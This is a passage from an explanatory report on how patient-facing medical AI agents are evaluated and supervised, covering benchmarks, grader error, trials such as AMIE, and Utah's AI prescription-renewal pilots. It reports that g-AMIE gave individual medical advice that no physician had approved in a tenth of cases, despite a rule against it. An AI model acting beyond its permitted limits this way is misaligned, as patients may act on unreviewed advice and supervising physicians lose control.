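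OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to its "noise ceiling", where differences between models reflect flaws in the marking more than differences in ability. It recommends *HealthBench Professional*, released in April 2026, for tracking further progress. According to the paper's abstract, the new test covers questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, and at least three physicians settle the criteria for each example. It is less suitable than the original for testing patient-facing agents, because clinicians describe a case very differently from patients.

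Comparisons with doctors on these tests need similar care. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. OpenAI designed both comparisons and sells the winning product. Doctors also don't normally work by writing chat replies, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged for the original HealthBench, according to The Decoder. On the phone, for example, a doctor would ask the patient a question and wait for the answer.

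### Worst-of-k scoring

A model can answer a question well on one attempt and badly on another. Worst-of-k scoring has the model answer each question k times and keeps only the lowest score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the HealthBench performance of OpenAI's o3 dropped by a third when scored on the worst of 16 replies per question.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) found a similar drop in agents that carry out physicians' tasks in electronic health records. The best agents completed 46% of 100 tasks but reliably solved only 28% over repeated attempts.

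Repetition also reveals what kind of failure a developer is dealing with. Suppose two agents each fail in 2% of conversations. Agent A has random lapses, so it fails 2% of the time in every scenario. Agent B always fails in the same 2% of scenarios and never in the others. With 16 runs per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one failure is

agent A: 1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

agent B: 2%

Agent B scores far better on this measure, although both agents are equally likely to fail a randomly chosen patient. Agent B's failures are easy to reproduce, so the developer has a good chance of fixing them, but until then every patient with one of those problems gets bad care. Agent A needs a check that catches lapses wherever they occur. Worst-of-k is a good way to find failures but a poor estimate of risk, because it scores the worst of several conversations and a patient has only one. The score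 also falls as k rises, so worst-of-5 and worst-of-16 results aren't comparable.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of conversations, and the grader has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Over 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

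The grader reports a failure rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and 84% of the failures it reports are false. If a new version of the agent failed twice as often, the reported rate would rise only to 6.8%, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, a standard formula from epidemiology recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

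Here that gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, or 1%.

The formula is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 94.5%, the same 5.9% would imply a true rate of about 0.4%, and if it were 95.5%, about 1.5%. Clinicians would have to label roughly 7,300 safe conversations to estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point.

The correction is more useful when failures are common. In the MATRIX results, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 31% of conversations. Correcting for the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity lowers that to about 18%. But the specificity was measured on only 80 safe conversations, so it could be off by about eight points, and the true failure rate could be from 9% to 25%. For red flags related to the call, the correction lowers the average failure rate only from 82% to 79%. False alarms therefore can't explain the poor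 result on emergencies, unless the grader's specificity was much lower on those conversations than on the ones used to validate it.

Changing the grader can change the result too. Inspect Evals reran 250 conversations from HealthBench Consensus with gpt-4o-mini as the grader. The error rates were 20.1% for o1, 21.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8%, 12% and 8% in OpenAI's original results. The grader may not account for the whole gap, because the rerun used a small part of the test and a later version of Gemini. Still, error rates from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

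When real failures are rarer than the grader's false alarms, clinicians need to read the flagged conversations. In the example above, they would read 590 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find 95 of the 100 failures. The other five are much harder to find, because only about one unflagged transcript in 1,900 contains a failure. A random sample of 500 would probably contain none. To estimate how many failures the grader misses, it is more efficient to plant known failures among the transcripts and count how many it catches, provided that the planted failures resemble the agent's real mistakes.

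Clinicians should also judge any failure that could kill someone, and any new type of failure that the grader hasn't been tested on. Two clinicians should judge each transcript independently, and a third should settle disagreements, so that the grader isn't measured against one doctor's opinion.

### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation is most useful for testing rare emergencies. If one headache patient in 1,000 has a brain bleed, a service would need a million real headache consultations to see 1,000 bleeds, and some of those patients would come to harm during the test. A developer can simulate 1,000 bleeds without putting anyone at risk, vary the patient's age, spelling and mood while keeping the illness the same, and rerun the whole set whenever the model or its instructions change. Cases that earlier versions failed should stay in the set permanently, because a new version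 may fail them again.

The pass rate from such a set isn't the rate at which patients will come to harm, since the developer chose the mix of cases. To estimate that, the developer has to weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of real conversations × failure rate in that scenario)

Data from real use is needed to measure the shares and to find behaviours that nobody put in the scenarios. For example, a daughter may start answering for her mother halfway through, or a patient may type "no" to every question to get the prescription faster. MATRIX includes interruptions and garbled speech because its designers had seen or imagined them. It covers only text conversations about routine, mostly elective care, so it doesn't cover a breathless patient who can't finish a sentence on the phone.

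Related models can also share blind spots. If the model playing the patient associates heart attacks only with crushing chest pain, it may never describe one as indigestion. The agent is then never tested on that harder case, and the grader finds no error in the transcript. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors were strongly correlated in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

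The correct answer can even leak from the simulated patient to the agent. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn each of 1,000 real emergency records into a conversation between a nurse and a pilgrim at the Hajj. GPT-5.2 under-triaged 68.5% of the most urgent cases when it was given only the record, and 5.5% when it was also given the conversation. They suggest that the conversations bring out red flags missing from the records.

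Their own check suggests another explanation. In 50 of the conversations, every clinical fact was already in the record, word for word or rephrased. But GPT-4.1, which wrote the patient's lines, had the correct triage level for each case and instructions to match the patient's behaviour to it, from barely responsive at the most urgent level to mainly seeking reassurance at the least urgent. It also had instructions to keep urgent conversations shorter. GPT-5.2 could have inferred the triage level from these cues. Two nurses rated most of a sample of the conversations as realistic, but a realistic conversation can still reveal the triage level. A fairer test would withhold that level from the model that writes the patient's lines.

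## Studies with real patients and the evidence needed to rule out rare harm

Simulations can't show how often an agent harms real patients, so a developer eventually has to test it with real patients, under enough supervision to keep them safe.

### The AMIE study in Boston

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. Brodeur and colleagues recruited adults who had booked an urgent-care appointment for a single complaint. The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant. They also excluded anyone with a mental health complaint, because AMIE had never been validated for such complaints.

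Each patient typed to AMIE up to five days before the appointment. A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call, with instructions to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
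4. The patient asked to stop.

Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. This protected the patients, but it also meant no patient left with only AMIE's answer.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. The physicians stopped no conversations for safety reasons, but they did raise something from the conversation with three patients. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected the date of an operation. The first two concerned emergencies, which the clinic had tried to screen out. AMIE sent nobody to emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to do so has not been studied with real patients. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them easier to deal with.

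Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians read the records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each, without seeing AMIE's output. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was among the first seven on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73, and first in 55 (56%).

These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the treating clinicians before the appointment, and if a clinician adopted a wrong suggestion from it, AMIE could be scored as correct. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the list. In 57% of the others, they thought the AMIE conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE scored somewhat higher in the 52 unconfirmed cases than in the 46 confirmed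 by a test, but the difference was not significant, and simpler illnesses could also explain it.

AMIE's confidence also rose as conversations went on, whether or not AMIE was right. That confidence would therefore have been little help in choosing which cases to hand to a clinician.

For each patient, AMIE wrote a management plan that neither the patient nor the treating clinician saw. Panels of three physicians rated these plans and the clinicians' own without being told which was which. The ratings did not differ significantly for safety or appropriateness, but the panels rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE did well considering that the clinicians had its transcript and could also examine the patient and read the medical record. But no patient followed AMIE's plans, so the study provides no evidence about what would happen to people who did.

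After 50 conversations, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but the results combine two systems, each tested on about 50 patients.

### What zero events can prove

If an event has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

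(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

| Cases without an event | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The AMIE result is therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 3 safety stops per 100 conversations, or about 300 a month at a service with 10,000 monthly consultations. For each of the two models separately, the upper limit is nearly 6%. The rate of safety stops may also differ from the rate of harm. If the supervising physicians noticed only half of the dangerous conversations, up to about 6% of all conversations could have been dangerous.

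Excluding a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an event, and a safe agent can easily fail that test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of no events in 3,000 cases is only 22%. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000. A developer can allow for one event, which raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700. The developer has to fix the number of cases and allowed events in advance, because adding patients until the upper confidence limit falls below 1 in 1,000 will eventually pass an unsafe agent.

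### Missed emergencies need their own denominator

Three thousand harmless colds say nothing about whether an agent recognises a heart attack. If 1% of patients have an emergency, a study of 3,000 people contains about 30 emergencies. Even if the agent catches all 30, the upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The agent could still be missing almost one emergency in ten. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require it to catch 299 emergencies in a row, which would take about 30,000 ordinary consultations. No patients in the AMIE study were sent to emergency care, so the study provides no estimate of the miss rate.

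An enriched sample, which deliberately includes more of the patients who matter most, makes this far more practical. Researchers could have the agent interview people in an emergency department while they wait for a doctor, without letting its advice affect their care. If 20% of them have a real emergency, about 1,500 patients would supply the 299. The researchers can then combine the miss rate with the share of emergencies among the agent's ordinary users:

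missed emergencies per consultation = share with an emergency × miss rate

If 1% of users have an emergency and the agent misses fewer than 1% of those emergencies, it would miss fewer than 1 emergency in 10,000 consultations. Showing this by counting missed emergencies in ordinary use would take about 20 times as many patients.

The calculation holds only if emergencies in the hospital resemble those among the agent's users. Hospital emergencies are probably more obvious, because patients in the waiting room have already realised that something is badly wrong, while a woman who mistakes her heart attack for heartburn is still at home. Researchers also need to include atypical cases, for example by recruiting older people with diabetes who call a nurse phone line about indigestion and following all of them up to learn who had a heart attack. They need to measure needless referrals in ordinary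 users, because an emergency department has too few people with trivial complaints to measure them there.

### Larger trials

Several trials of patient-facing agents are much larger than the AMIE study but mostly measure other outcomes. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, a review of agents for heart and metabolic disease, found few randomized studies. These were generally short and modest in size, and measured outcomes such as knowledge and satisfaction.

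One of the largest studies took place at two hospitals in western China, where patients often see a specialist without a referral. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA before the consultation, to use it with a staff member's help, or to receive usual care. PreA interviewed the patient and wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests for the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, and the PreA patients found communication easier.

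None of the trial's main outcomes measured harm. A shorter consultation could mean the doctor got the history faster, or that a plausible report led the doctor to stop asking questions. Tao and colleagues found no systematic difference between the groups in the doctors' notes. This is weak evidence against the second explanation, because in roughly a quarter of cases the doctor had written nothing to compare with PreA's report.

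*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, run in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google agent. The four versions that drew out more information with follow-up questions were more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Across 517 cases, the agent's list of five diagnoses was more likely to include the right one than lists by clinicians who read the same conversation (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so this comparison measures reasoning from a transcript and not the ability to run a consultation.

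The study could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Someone who was falsely reassured and never saw a doctor would have had no diagnosis to report. If researchers had followed up all 13,917 people for serious harm and found none, they could have excluded a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 4,600. With 1,228 people, the limit would be about 1 in 400.

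A third trial directly examined the safety of what the agent wrote. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that prepares Americans for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had minimal instructions. They analyzed 866 conversations with 802 people. Among survey respondents, 73.8% felt prepared for the visit after using the agent, compared with 57.0% after the basic chatbot. Clinicians rated every step as safe in 93.7% of the agent's conversations and 96.4% of the chatbot's, a difference that was not significant.

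The clinicians rated only completed conversations, but 42% of all conversations ended early, some perhaps because the agent was making mistakes. Only 95 surveys came back two weeks later, and 59 of them recorded a visit to a clinician. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings, so a company can't treat patients' satisfaction as evidence that the advice is safe.

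There is less evidence on treatment. *Design and architecture of a generative AI supported nonphysician delivered model* (Navarese, 2026) describes an AI assistant that recommends drugs for heart failure. In a pilot trial with 60 patients, non-medical staff delivered the assistant's recommendations to one group. After 12 weeks, that group was closer to the recommended drug treatment than the patients treated by doctors or nurses. This is promising for a condition in which many patients get too little medicine. But only some of the 60 patients used the assistant. If 30 did and none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 10%.

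Google's next study may provide a direct comparison with ordinary care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a randomized trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing, and no results appear to have been published as of October 2026.

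### Compared with what?

These trials compared agents with usual care, with a basic chatbot and with clinicians reading transcripts. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such studies, warns that the comparison groups are often poorly matched. For example, one group may get an engaging chatbot while the other gets minimal education, so some of the benefit may come from the attention rather than the advice.

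The most useful comparison is with what the agent's users would otherwise do, and this varies. Suppose that clinicians get 95% of emergencies to hospital in time and the agent gets 85%, while 40% of people with an emergency go in time without any advice. If a fifth of the agent's users would otherwise have seen a clinician and the rest would have had no advice, the share reaching hospital without the agent is

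0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

The agent's 85% is a large improvement. But if 90% of people would otherwise have seen a clinician, the share without the agent is 89.5%, and the agent makes things worse. The agent breaks even when about 82% would otherwise have seen a clinician. Researchers can avoid guessing these shares by offering the agent to a random half of a population and following up everyone, including those who never use it.

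Many people would otherwise use a search engine. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* reports that 53% of 292 urology patients who had tried a GPT-4 chatbot in 2024 thought language models answered questions better than search engines. This figure reflects the patients' preference and doesn't measure accuracy. In the Oxford study, people who used their normal sources, mostly search engines, were better at naming a relevant condition than people who used a language model.

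For other patients, the alternative is no care. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes widespread undertreatment of high blood pressure and mental illness in the United States. An agent that is somewhat worse than a doctor could still help these patients. This argument applies only to people who would otherwise go without care, so a company that makes it should show that its users are in that position.

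### Is it enough to be no worse than a doctor?

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Patient Care Online's *AI Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* describes one. After a year, 31.7% of people referred to an AI-led diabetes prevention program had met the targets for reducing their risk, compared with 31.9% of those referred to human coaches. The difference was within the margin. People referred to the AI program were also more likely to start it.

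Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence, because a small study can miss a large difference. In Tan and colleagues' trial, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in safety ratings runs from 8 percentage points worse than the basic chatbot to 3 points better. The AMIE study's comparison of management plans has the same weakness because it included only 98 cases.

A non-inferiority trial of missed emergencies would have to be very large. If clinicians miss 5% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the number of emergencies needed in each group is about

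2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 6.2 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

With the factor of 6.2 in the sample-size formula, an agent that is exactly as good as clinicians has an 80% chance of passing at a one-sided 5% significance level. If 1% of patients have an emergency, each group needs about 150,000 people. The study would need far fewer if it enriched the sample with emergency patients, or if the agent and a clinician assessed the same patients.

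Matching clinicians is a reasonable minimum for an agent that replaces them, provided that missed emergencies and severe harm are each compared separately. In an average over all outcomes, shorter waits could offset extra deaths. The margin by which the agent may be worse also needs justification, since 2 percentage points would allow 20 more missed emergencies per 1,000. If a company compares the first version with clinicians but each later version only with the one before it, five versions could each pass while being 2 points worse than their comparator, and the fifth would be 10 points worse than clinicians.

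An agent can also match doctors' average error rate but make a different pattern of errors. Doctors who miss 5% of emergencies don't all miss the same ones, so a second opinion may save a patient. An agent might misread one kind of asthma attack in every patient who has it, and asking the agent again may not help.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to requiring studies of thousands of patients is that the delay harms people. If the agent is better than the care patients have now, they go without that better care for every month the study takes.

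The objection assumes that the agent works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. Enrolling enough people is also easier than it sounds. A service with 10,000 consultations a month has 3,000 in about nine days, and Breda and colleagues enrolled almost 14,000 people in under a year. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah, a study of AI-supported care for high blood pressure and related conditions that began in June 2026 aims to enroll 6,800. Finding out what happened to everyone afterwards is slower and more expensive than enrolling them. Patients in a trial can also benefit from the agent while clinicians check its decisions, so gathering evidence doesn't have to mean withholding the agent from patients.

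The objection is much stronger for very rare harms. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 patients without an event, and no developer could reasonably be expected to study that many before release. Drug trials are also too small to reveal the rarest side effects, which emerge only when many more people take the drug.

The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how much harm the agent's worst plausible mistake would do. Testing on 3,000 patients would be excessive for an agent that can only choose between mild acne creams, if the main danger is a rash that clears up when the patient stops using the cream. But 3,000 ordinary consultations would be far too few for an agent that tells people whether their chest pain can wait.

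## Clinician review and its withdrawal in stages

No developer can rule out very rare harms before release. Utah therefore lets companies start with a clinician checking every decision their agent makes, and allows less checking as results come in. This protects patients only if clinicians can still stop mistakes at each stage, and if good results show that the agent needs less supervision.

### What a reviewer can still stop

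A clinician can watch the conversation live, approve the agent's decision before it takes effect (prospective review), check every decision afterwards (retrospective review), or check only a sample. The table compares these options for a service with 10,000 cases a month. The figures are based on guesses of 15 minutes to watch a conversation and 2 minutes to review a finished case.

| Form of review | What the clinician sees | Clinician time per month | What the clinician can still stop |
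|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | 2,500 hours | Bad advice, before the patient acts on it |
| Approval before release | The transcript or a summary, and the proposed decision | 333 hours | A wrong prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Review of every case afterwards | The same | 333 hours | Later doses, but not those already taken |
| Review of a 10% sample afterwards | The same, for 1,000 cases | 33 hours | Later doses for patients in the sample, and repeats of the same mistake |

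Reviewing every case after the decision instead of before it spares patients the wait but saves clinicians no time. An important argument for these agents is that clinicians are scarce, but review takes less of their time only at the sampling stage, when they no longer read most patients' cases.

The harm from a late review depends on the drug. If a reviewer checks renewals once a week, a patient taking ibuprofen with apixaban could spend another six days at risk of a bleed before anyone notices, while a patient using the wrong acne cream for that long would usually only get sore skin.

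Reviewing a sample of cases is a poor way to protect individual patients. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 cases a month and makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000, or ten a month. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten mistakes, and a 5% sample has a 40% chance. At either rate, on average, at least nine of the ten affected patients get no review.

Only a supervisor following the conversation live can easily ask a question the agent missed. If a patient doesn't mention taking ibuprofen and the agent doesn't ask, nothing in the text looks wrong to someone reading the case later. That reviewer can send the case back with a question, but only after noticing that it wasn't asked.

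### Interview by agent, decision by physician

Google built g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but must not give the patient individual medical advice. It drafts a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, along with a message to the patient. A physician later reviews the drafts and must approve them before release.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compares g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians, one of primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison used 60 scripted cases in a remote version of the exams that medical schools hold with actors as patients. Like g-AMIE, both groups had to withhold advice and leave the decision to a supervising physician.

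g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of cases, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 91.7%. The primary care physicians broke the rule more often, in some cases giving advice as many as four times. g-AMIE also took more complete histories. It scored 64.2% for drawing out all the red-flag symptoms, while the two groups of clinicians scored 40.0% and 51.7%. After the supervising physicians had reviewed the drafts, raters preferred g-AMIE's notes and patient messages to the clinicians'.

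The comparison gave g-AMIE an advantage, because clinicians normally explain and advise as they talk to a patient, and here they had to hold back. It is good evidence that an agent can prepare a case for a physician, but it doesn't show that the agent and its supervisor would do better than a doctor in an ordinary consultation.

The results also show two gaps in approval before release. In a tenth of the cases, g-AMIE gave advice that no physician had approved. At 10,000 consultations a month, 1,000 patients would get advice they might act on before a physician reads it. The second gap is the missing red flags, which the supervising physician has to infer from what the note leaves out.

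### When reviewers accept wrong output

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when they would have done better alone. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

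These percentages can't be applied to prescription review, which is a different task from reading a scan, but they do show that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. Reviewers can also be too sceptical. In the NOHARM experiment by Wu and colleagues, physicians left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions.

Automation bias also distorts the figure that companies use to argue for less review. Concordance is the share of cases in which the agent's decision matches the reviewing clinician's. If reviewers accept every correct decision, then

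concordance = 1 − (agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches)

Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases:

| Errors the reviewer catches | Concordance | Errors that reach patients, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 10 |
| 50% | 95% | 50 |
| 20% | 98% | 80 |

The agent is the same in every row, but it looks better the less carefully the reviewers read. Less careful review therefore lets the company argue sooner that it no longer needs reviewers.

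One objection is that clinician review will turn into a formality. If an agent makes one dangerous recommendation in 200, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each case will see one, on average, in almost seven hours of work. After approving 199 sound recommendations, the reviewer has little reason to read the next one closely, and even less if their employer wants fast service. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because its mistakes become rarer.

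Imperfect review still helps, because a reviewer who catches half of the dangerous mistakes halves the harm. Physicians in Utah have rejected about one in eleven of the renewals that Doctronic's agent recommended, so they were not simply approving everything. A company can keep reviewers alert by limiting how many cases they read in an hour, test them by planting errors, and have them decide before they see the agent's answer.

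The reply is convincing for an agent that often makes mistakes, but for one that rarely does, it is convincing only if the company uses those measures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes outside stress tests of the software and independent review of its decisions, but no test of the reviewers.

### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed their 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. It covers Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of nearly 200 listed drugs. The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to the company's proposal, which the AI office made part of the agreement, a patient can ask for a physician at any point and must see a clinician after a limited number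 of renewals. Pharmacists can tell that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The agreement has three phases. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In the first two phases, they also assess whether the agent took an accurate history, screened properly for interactions and reasoned soundly. That is better than asking only whether they agree with the decision, but they can't fully check a history without talking to the patient.

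Doctronic has to report to the state every month. The reports must give:

- the number of renewals the agent approved and refused
- how often physicians agreed with its approvals and with its refusals
- user complaints
- excerpts from a random sample of cases

Doctronic must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but the agreement sets no deadline for these reports. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the pilot.

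The agreement requires benchmarks for concordance but gives no number, so an outsider can't tell from it what result would keep the company in the first phase. Its other benchmarks include the share of requests the agent approves and, in the last phase, how quickly the prescription reaches the pharmacy. These measures describe the service, but using them as targets would reward an agent for referring fewer patients to a physician. The state's FAQ says companies gain nothing by referring fewer patients.

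Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's results for its first five months, released in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the agent would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 would go to the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them.

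The sample was small, and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. They had a reason to agree with the company's product, so the true rate of bad recommendations could be higher than 9%. It could also be lower if some disagreements reflected preference rather than error. The state has started an independent review. The 91% agreement rate is well below the 99.2% that Doctronic had reported from urgent care, though that figure measured a different decision.

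The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an outside team that found potential vulnerabilities when users tried to misuse the system. But the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

The state has since tightened the terms. Under the old rule, as the FAQ describes it, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because the pilot could previously have relaxed the review of both blood-pressure tablets and blood thinners after 240 prescriptions for the former and 10 for the latter.

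The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the drug list. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, can cause dependence. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones. Both drugs were on the list in the signed agreement, even though the state had medical professionals review the pilot before launch.

Physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026, when the pilot's first term was due to end and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

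### The licensing board objects

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The directors of the AI office and the licensing division refused to suspend the pilot, because a physician was approving every renewal before it went out. They also cited the clinical questions the agent asks before each renewal. They invited the board to examine the concordance data and comment on future proposals.

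This is a good answer for the first phase. It doesn't settle the board's main objection, which applies fully once clinicians stop reading renewals before they go out. The dispute is then about whether the agent's questions amount to the assessment the board has in mind. A trial could test this by comparing the number of side effects and outdated treatments the agent finds with the number clinicians find when they renew prescriptions in their usual way.

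The American College of Physicians entered the dispute with a joint letter to the board's chair. The College acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the renewals for now, but objected to the plan to later let renewals go out without a physician's prior sign-off. It also argued that concordance rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) sides with the company. It presents the pilot as affordable care that doctors and officials are trying to slow down, and stresses that patients still need a doctor for a new prescription. It also quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asking whether AI prescriptions would lead to diagnostic tests. Less than four months later, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and writes the first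 prescription. The article's reassurance about new prescriptions therefore no longer applied to every pilot, although diagnosing acne in this way isn't a diagnostic test.

The board did gain influence. According to the state's FAQ, the board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval.

### Legion Health, August AI and Expect Fitness

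Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines, such as the common antidepressants called SSRIs, for patients already taking them. It is not allowed to handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and send the patient to a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

Legion's agreement, unlike Doctronic's, sets numerical thresholds for reducing review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary, physicians must review the first 250 requests before release and agree with the agent on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after release and must agree on more than 99%. The company moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both thresholds.

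August AI renews medicines for stable adults with chronic conditions. According to Holland & Knight, the system compares each request with Surescripts data and screens for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the first list has about 148 medicines, starting with lower-risk ones, and that the pilot adds better links to health records. Those links could help reviewers as much as the agent by showing a diagnosis or hospital stay that the patient didn't mention.

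The state announced the August AI pilot in October 2026, along with one from Expect Fitness. Expect Fitness's software assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans, which licensed physical therapists review at first. According to HealthDay, both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

| Pilot | Before release | After release | Latest reported status |
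|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Prior review of every renewal, October 2026 |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Authorised, with no phase given in the state's summary |
| August AI | Every refill at first | In later phases | Authorised October 2026, must notify the state before starting |
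| Expect Fitness | Every plan at first | In later phases | Authorised October 2026, must notify the state before starting |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% a month | Began 5 October 2026 with prior review |

### Nolla's first-time prescriptions

Nolla's agent has a harder task than the renewal agents because no clinician has made a diagnosis or chosen a drug. The state has kept the possible harm small by letting the agent prescribe only eight creams and gels, and only to adults with mild or moderate acne. The agent must refuse or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the medicines unsuitable. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists a weakened immune system as an exclusion.

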